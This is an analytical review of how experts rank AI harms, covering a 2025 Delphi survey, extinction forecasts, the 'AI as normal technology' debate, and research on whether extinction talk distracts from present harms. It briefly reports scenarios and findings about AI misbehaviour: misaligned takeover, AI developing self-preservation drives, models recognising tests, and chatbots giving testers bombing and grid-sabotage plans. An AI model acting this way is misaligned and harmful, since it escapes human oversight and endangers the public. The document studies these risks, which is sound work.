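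The accumulative hypothesis also predicts that recovery will slow down. If hospitals take three days to restore services after an attack this year and three weeks after a similar attack in 2030, their resilience has probably fallen. If the harms were separate and did not build on each other, recovery times would stay about the same. Researchers would have to compare regions that suffered similar shocks but differed in their earlier exposure to AI harms, because a common cause such as poverty could make a region both distrustful and slow to recover.

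Collecting such data is harder than counting incidents. Li, Jiang and Liu explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that slow harms produce no single event to investigate, have several possible causes and may affect only some people. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led them to it. The order of events also matters, and a later correction can undo earlier damage.

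A general index of resilience might mislead. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) stresses that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. The Covid-19 study shows how badly an index can fail, since countries with high scores on the standard measures of pandemic preparedness did not have lower infection rates. Even perfect data on smaller shocks could not show whether a collapse would be permanent.

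### Present harms as existential risks

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some work on present harms also addresses existential risk. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes this case for jobs, arguing that lost prosperity and poorer education could polarise and destabilise societies. In the simple model above, making society 1% more resilient would lower the yearly risk of collapse by about 2%, whether the next shock came from AI, a virus or a war.

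Some present harms matter more for survival than others. A biased hiring program wrongs the people it rejects, which is reason enough to fix it, but it threatens civilisation only if such treatment weakens cooperation on a large scale. Bales suggests focusing on harms that concentrate power or damage society's ability to think and act together. That would favour protecting elections, independent news and emergency services that can run without AI.

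Kasirzadeh also proposes that governments oversee AI differently, through a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This network would work alongside central control of the most advanced AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that more extreme scenarios still need study, even when there is good reason to reduce human weaknesses. Trust between neighbours, for example, might save many lives in a pandemic, but it would do little to stop a system that could already overpower everyone.

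## Which harms do experts consider most likely and most severe?

In late 2025, experts rated 24 risks from AI and thought catastrophe was most likely to come from AI with dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. They thought misalignment was a slightly less likely cause. But they counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so their figures aren't estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

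### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously in rounds and can change their answers after seeing those of others and the reasons for them. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

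Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm. With new measures, only five were still above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power concentration | 18.0% | 11% |
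| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | above 10% | 11% |
| Discrimination | above 5% | 5–10% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

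"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The sudden catastrophe story therefore falls partly in this category and partly in misalignment, and the 9% is not the panel's estimate of an AI takeover. The misalignment category also includes much smaller failures. One expert noted that misaligned agents could cause billions of dollars in losses without any catastrophe.

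The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power concentration (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by average severity, which gives a different order. False information comes fifth on that list, ahead of environmental harm, although it has a lower chance of catastrophe than environmental harm does. The top five all score between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they are practically tied.

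Each expert also named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% chose them, and power concentration came second with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Experts may worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture, or they may know less about risks outside their own field.

Pragmatic measures more than halved the figure for competition but lowered the one for environmental harm by only about five points. One panellist said power concentration was hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Another thought inequality was too deeply rooted in the economy for such measures to remove. Both explanations are plausible, but the study described the measures in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Higher figures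 can also fall by more points. The second column is therefore a poor guide to which policies would work.

The panel judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments to be the most responsible for reducing the risks. It considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors across most risks. Airline passengers also bear dangers that others, namely engineers and regulators, have to prevent, but aviation has binding standards and liability, which AI mostly lacks.

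One panellist objected that users should bear more of the responsibility for discrimination, since nobody blames a knife manufacturer for a stabbing. This argument makes some sense when the user decides what to do with the tool, but it doesn't help a rejected job applicant, who never used the software and had no say in how the employer used it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm that is hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told the experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a risk could qualify through financial losses alone. Over five years, $100 billion is about $2.50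 a year for each person on Earth. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it after a pilot test because some existing harms already exceeded it.

Two experts on the panel expected AI to cause widespread discrimination, but only one expected the harm to reach the threshold for catastrophe. That expert thought even pragmatic measures would probably not keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. The other, assuming no new measures, put 70% on "substantial" harm, 30% on "severe" harm and 0% on catastrophe.

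A harm can also be nearly certain but unlikely to be catastrophic, so biased hiring software, which already harms people, can easily rank below a weapon that nobody has built yet. The experts' expected level of harm tended to cluster around "substantial", which meant, for example, up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million.

Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds are not equivalent and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the 18.0% for power concentration may refer to a much larger loss than the 12.8% for false information, and the gap between the two figures understates how much the two risks differ.

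It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. One panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The panellist's example was a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups, so some patients miss out on transplants and die. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. An expert who blamed the formula for all of these deaths would rate the harm much higher than one who compared the formula with the likely alternative.

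MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the ratings into one figure, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they were all descriptions of the same event. The study did not examine which case is closer to the truth.

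AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the researchers left it out of the published ranking. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of them to an AI system. The researchers asked experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. AI welfare received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that experts consider it unimportant. The scale didn't directly cover harm to animals either. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the mass suffering story, whose events would probably come well after 2030 anyway.

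### Which existential catastrophe? A survey from 2020

An older survey, sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, looked only at existential catastrophes. The 75 who replied assumed that AI had caused one and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios were Bostrom's single system that quickly takes over; the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*; a war that AI had made possible or worse; and deliberate misuse.

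The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Individual researchers disagreed strongly, even though the medians for the five scenarios were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

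The median respondent assigned a 50% probability to the three misaligned-AI scenarios combined. But 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since entering the field. They may have come to doubt Bostrom's argument or decided that something else would probably happen first.

These percentages don't show how likely any catastrophe is. Suppose two researchers both give the war scenario 10%. If one thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 2% and the other thinks it is 50%, their actual estimates for that scenario are 0.2% and 5%. The survey also drew on a small community of people who already worked on AI safety or governance, and those who didn't reply may have had different views. It predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it does show that people who took existential risk seriously disagreed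 about the main danger.

### Forecasts of extinction

The best-known figures on extinction come from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

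The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and the tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The Delphi study reports means, so a few very worried experts can raise its figures in the same way. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that median dates for advanced AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers or the full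 automation of labour. The two questions aren't identical, but a gap that large suggests many respondents had no settled forecast.

Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecast of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, from the 2023 results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They also cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range, but one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of the panel's one million.

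Prominent individuals often give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction. Two opinions are too few to represent experts in general, and these may have been chosen because they support the paper's case for halting the race to superintelligence.

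### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

| Study | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario survey, 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | Each scenario's share, if AI causes an existential catastrophe | Medians of 10–12.5% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
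| Tournament, 2023 | Forecasters | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, by 2030 | Means from above 5% to 21.5% |

Converting one row into another requires knowing how likely a $100 billion loss is to grow into something that kills everyone. A person could, without contradiction, put the chance of such a loss by 2030 at 20% and the chance of extinction this century at 1%. The figures also come from different years, and opinions move quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, the median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047. The Delphi panel finished before METR measured the faster progress at Anthropic.

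The choice of respondents affects every row. AI researchers know the technology, but that doesn't make them good at predicting wars or the behaviour of governments, and some may be reluctant to think badly of their own work. Specialists in AI risk have thought more about what could go wrong, but people often choose that career because they are already worried. Research on long-range forecasting has found that experts in a subject often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, do. But that record comes from questions whose answers are now known, and it may not show how well they can predict human extinction.

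The Delphi study's comparisons between risks also depend partly on who rated each one. Some experts nominated themselves for the panel, and every expert rated only the risks they knew about. Discrimination had 100 raters, misalignment 125 and environmental harm only 34. People who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously than others do. Only nine of the experts worked at leading AI companies, while 102 worked at universities. About 79% came from Europe or North America, which matters for the ratings of unemployment and discrimination because both depend heavily on a country's laws and institutions.

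In an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, describes the results as things that experts think "are worth paying attention to now", not predictions that they will happen. The study gives good reason to take weapons, cyberattacks and power concentration as seriously as misalignment over the next few years, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

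### What do other people think?

Polls of people who chose to take part are weak evidence about public opinion. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* reports a 2025 poll by the website Live Science in which 46% of readers thought AI development should stop because of existential risks. Readers of a science website differ from the general public, and those who answer a poll about AI probably have stronger views than those who don't. Respondents may also want a halt without expecting a disaster, since someone may consider even a 1% chance of extinction high enough to stop.

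Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the researcher survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who attend such events. The audience also answered more than two years later than the researchers, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and considered AI development that continued "unimpeded". A pollster would have to ask random samples of the public and researchers the same question at the same time to find out whether the public is more worried.

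## What must one believe to put each harm first?

Two people who agree on how likely each harm is can still disagree about which to work on first, because one cares mostly about people alive today and the other about everyone who could ever live. Different forecasts can also lead people with the same values to disagree. One may expect superintelligence within a few years, while another expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

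Four factual questions matter most: how capable AI becomes and how soon, how quickly it spreads, whether AI systems acquire goals of their own, and whether institutions adapt in time. Four moral questions also matter: how much future people count, whether suffering matters more than happiness, whether fairness matters apart from the total amount of good, and how seriously to take tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

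| Harm to put first | Factual beliefs that favour it | Moral beliefs that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | AI makes more and more decisions about people, and larger dangers are remote or hard to reduce | Fairness matters even when the total stays the same |
| Unemployment | AI can soon do most work, firms adopt it quickly and new tasks don't keep up | Losses to displaced workers matter even if the average person gains |
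| Gradual loss of control | AI spreads widely and institutions fail to correct it | People should govern themselves even if they could live comfortably without doing so |
| Sudden catastrophe | AI becomes extremely capable before anyone can control it or stop its misuse | Everyone's death is bad enough, and far worse if future people count |
| Mass suffering | Digital minds can suffer, and work done now can protect them | Future and non-human beings count, suffering has extra weight and small probabilities matter |

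Concern about unfair treatment relies on the fewest predictions, since it already happens. But putting it first also requires believing either that the larger dangers are unlikely or hard to reduce, or that fairness takes priority over them.

One can put sudden catastrophe first without believing that AI will make a sudden jump in capability or have its own goals. Adamczewski (2019) notes in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that only Bostrom's single-system scenario needs such a jump, because that system has to outpace all other AI and not just people. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give its users, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, so someone who is certain that AI will always be a tool could still put extinction first.

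### The case for slow diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology itself improves very quickly.

Researchers invent a method, then companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. Each step takes time, and a better model speeds up only some steps. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

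Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. Mistakes like this give hospitals a reason to adopt complex models cautiously. Even where the stakes are lower, people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

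Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first solving alignment. They recommend audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

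They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

On this view, discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and power concentration matter far more than an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms are extremely serious, though unlikely to be existential. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for anyone using it to rank catastrophes.

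Critics challenge the historical comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can be gradual and still be unlike earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that an AI that becomes superhuman at coding might develop general skills and improve quickly in other areas without much feedback from ordinary users. If so, slow organisations would not necessarily slow AI progress.

### How the view looks in late 2026

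*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts instead that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. For the economy as a whole, this prediction has held up well so far. American productivity is growing at close to its long-run average, and there is no mass unemployment, although young workers have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI.

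*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk from July, argues that adoption is slow partly because AI's reliability has improved slowly. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time and knowing when an answer is wrong, rose by only five or ten percentage points. For example, an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

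Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that part eight times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{8} \approx 0.71$$

of the old time, so an engineer would get about 1.4 times as much done. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.5. This helps explain how Anthropic's engineers can ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, without producing eight times as much useful work. But METR's central estimate is that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that is right, AI is probably helping with more than the coding.

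The claims about AI's abilities have held up less well. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof makes the gap in creativity look much smaller, but it doesn't refute Narayanan's whole account, because he had also said that AI does best on tasks whose results people can verify, and computers and mathematicians can check a proof. His claim about research has more support. In August, he and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*.

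They have also become clearer about what would prove them wrong. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2026, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Even then, he expects outside limits to remain, since trials of a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years however quickly an AI designs it. METR's findings make such a break more plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

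Slow adoption offers much less protection against attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they argue separately for countering misuse with stronger defences. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that American government investigators posing as attackers obtained usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid from four leading chatbots, always in under 12 hours. An AI takeover that began inside an AI company wouldn't have to wait for outside adoption either.

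Kornbluh also quotes Anthropic's warning, in its stock market filing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". This warning is hard to reconcile with the assumption that organisations will trust AI only after it has proved itself. The case for slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to dismiss sudden catastrophe. The guide itself says that a reader can accept one conclusion without the other.

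The evidence that institutions can adapt is mixed. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, points out that the United States has successfully regulated railways and nuclear energy, and that its laws on dangerous products and negligence already apply to AI companies. But she says that money in politics often stops Congress from passing even popular measures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes governments in September as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", while OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. A company can pause training within days if it wants to, but people who expect institutions to adapt need a reason to think it will when pausing is expensive.

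### Two studies of why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in AI and received 111 responses. Most respondents were academics, and many of the others worked in industry or AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Field looked at which answers tended to go together.

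One cluster of people sees AI as a controllable tool. They believe it will have no goals of its own, developers can switch it off if it misbehaves, and others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. A second cluster sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without its own goals, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

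The clusters describe how answers correlate, not two separate camps. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a person can think that a risk is overstated but still deserves attention.

The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard of it. The term refers to Bostrom's point that power and survival help with almost any goal. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so ignorance may not be the cause of the disagreement. The survey also included at most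 about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasons for each, from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models labelled each reason as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models also inferred reasons that speakers left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

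The models then compared optimists with pessimists to find root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled another one. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. On jobs, about 48% concerned forecasts, 38% causes and 7% values. Values made up a larger share, about a third, in a debate about AI companions and human relationships.

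Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy have a typical disagreement about existential risk. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun, a leading AI researcher, expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a system that keeps changing itself, and that one failure could be final.

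The study is good evidence that optimists and pessimists about a particular harm disagree mainly about how the world works. But it doesn't show that disagreements about facts explain why people *rank* the harms differently, because it never compares people who put bias first with people who put extinction first. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction is unacceptable without agreeing on how much present injustice people should tolerate to make it slightly less likely. The speakers were also guests on one podcast, and interviewers may not press people on values that both sides take for granted.

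### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on preventing one of three harms. The numbers here are invented and are not estimates of the real risks. The first harm is certain and will take 10 million years of life from people alive today. The second is a 1% risk of extinction, in which 8 billion people would each lose 40 years of life. The third is a 0.001% risk of 10¹⁵ years of suffering among future beings. For now, assume that a year of suffering is as bad as a lost year of life.

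| Harm | Expected loss, in years | Share the budget can remove | Expected gain, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain harm | 10 million | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| Extinction | 3.2 billion | 0.01% | 320,000 |
| Vast suffering | 10 billion | 0.001% | 100,000 |

Vast suffering ranks first by expected loss and the certain harm ranks last, but the order reverses when the harms are ranked by what the budget can achieve. The foundation should care about this second ranking, shown in the last column, though it depends on the figures that are hardest to know. If the budget could remove 0.1% of the extinction risk instead of 0.01%, the gain would be 3.2 million years and extinction would rank first.

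The extinction figure includes only people alive today. Suppose extinction would also prevent 8 trillion years of future life, about a thousand years at today's population, and that a future year has *w* times the weight of a present one. The gain from work on extinction is then 320,000 + 8,000,000*w*, and the gain from work on vast suffering is 100,000*w*.

| Weight of a future year | Certain harm | Extinction | Vast suffering |
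|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 320,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,120,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 8,320,000 | 100,000 |

The certain harm comes first only if a future year counts for less than about 8.5% of a present one. Giving future beings less weight therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction, but preventing extinction can still come first even if that weight is small.

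Someone could also count future suffering in full but see no loss if happy people never exist. The gains would then be the original 1,000,000, 320,000 and 100,000. If they thought a year of extreme suffering was more than ten times as bad as a lost year of life, vast suffering would come first.

Ignoring tiny probabilities could change the order again. Suppose the foundation has a rule to disregard anything less likely than one in 10,000. It would drop vast suffering, which has a probability of one in 100,000, and keep extinction, which has a probability of one in 100. But its money would lower the probability of extinction by only one in a million. If the rule applies to the difference the money makes, the foundation would drop extinction too.

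These sums leave out fairness. If a biased program rejects one applicant and a firm hires an equally good one instead, total employment stays the same, so someone who cares only about totals may see no loss. Someone who cares about fairness would still say the rejected applicant was wronged. Counting harm to disadvantaged people twice would double the gain from preventing the certain harm, but some people would reject any exchange rate between fairness and years of life.

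Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past ones, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and personal estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that still help if the main assumptions are wrong. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a foundation with one grant to give still has to choose, and the calculations at least show which assumptions its choice depends on.

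### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Researchers can settle much of the argument about adoption by measuring how many hours people use AI, how often it fails and whether output per worker rises. They can also test some claims about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A fair contest between AI and teams of good forecasters could refute the first prediction.

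Whether AI systems have dangerous goals is harder to settle. Finding a system that secretly worked against its developers would be strong evidence of danger, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence of safety, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Past regulation shows what governments can do, but it is a limited guide to what they will do, because that depends partly on whether people expect them to fail and so give up.

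Long discussions between experts may not resolve the remaining disagreements. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months, yet their views barely converged. The participants may have been stubborn, but much of their disagreement was also about future events.

No experiment can show how much a future person should count or how many lost years of life equal a year of agony, but evidence can affect how people apply their values. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Research on consciousness could change that percentage, and with it the importance people give to digital suffering.

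Many real disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks this will make society richer and is no cause for concern, while Dalio considers it an emergency because he expects the gains to go to too few people. Data on wages and wealth could eventually show whether the gains spread, but not whether people harmed by a change that benefits the average person should get urgent help.

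## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about biased software or lost jobs. It is harder to tell whether extinction warnings take money and legislators' time away from addressing those harms, or whether the warnings mainly benefit AI companies.

### The complaint and its opposite

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw such warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

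Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, renewed the complaint in September 2026. She says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that existential risk is a more comfortable subject for AI companies than hacking, surveillance or war. She points out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, so the present harms aren't minor.

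The complaint combines four claims: that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms, that they draw research money away, that they lead politicians to regulate machines that don't exist yet, and that they benefit AI companies. Someone could accept any of these and reject the rest.

Others complain that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for larger ones. *Big bang, low bar* objects to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the first failure could be fatal, people have to prepare before they see any damage. Present harms may have crowded out such preparation in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. He did so partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised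 ones. But he also feared that the bill would burden the state's AI companies, so he may have cited other harms because that reason was more convenient.

### What people think after reading about extinction

The claim about public attention is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and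 how much it would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

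*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which only just missed significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not one of 0.42 points. With 69 hypotheses across the three studies, we would expect a few stray results. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against a large loss of concern, at least straight after reading.

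Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harms could end humanity. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference.

These experiments can't show whether talk of extinction diverts money or lawmaking from present harms. Participants can give two harms nine points each without having to divide a limited budget between them. The experiments also don't measure what newspapers print, and an editor could drop a story about biased hiring even if readers remained just as worried about it. IT Brew cites an analysis by the Tow Center, which studies journalism, that found the media paid disproportionate attention to existential risk. Reading five headlines is also a poor substitute for seeing years of coverage.

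### The argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians focus on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

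The claim about investment is the weakest. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Extra investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm.

Wealth and access explain executives' strong influence over AI policy better than extinction warnings do. Tobacco and energy executives also had a lot of influence, even though they usually played down the dangers of their products.

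On the third effect, the paper found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards the future. It notes that Google's chief executive called biased results from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This part of the paper is now outdated, because by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own technology in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations.

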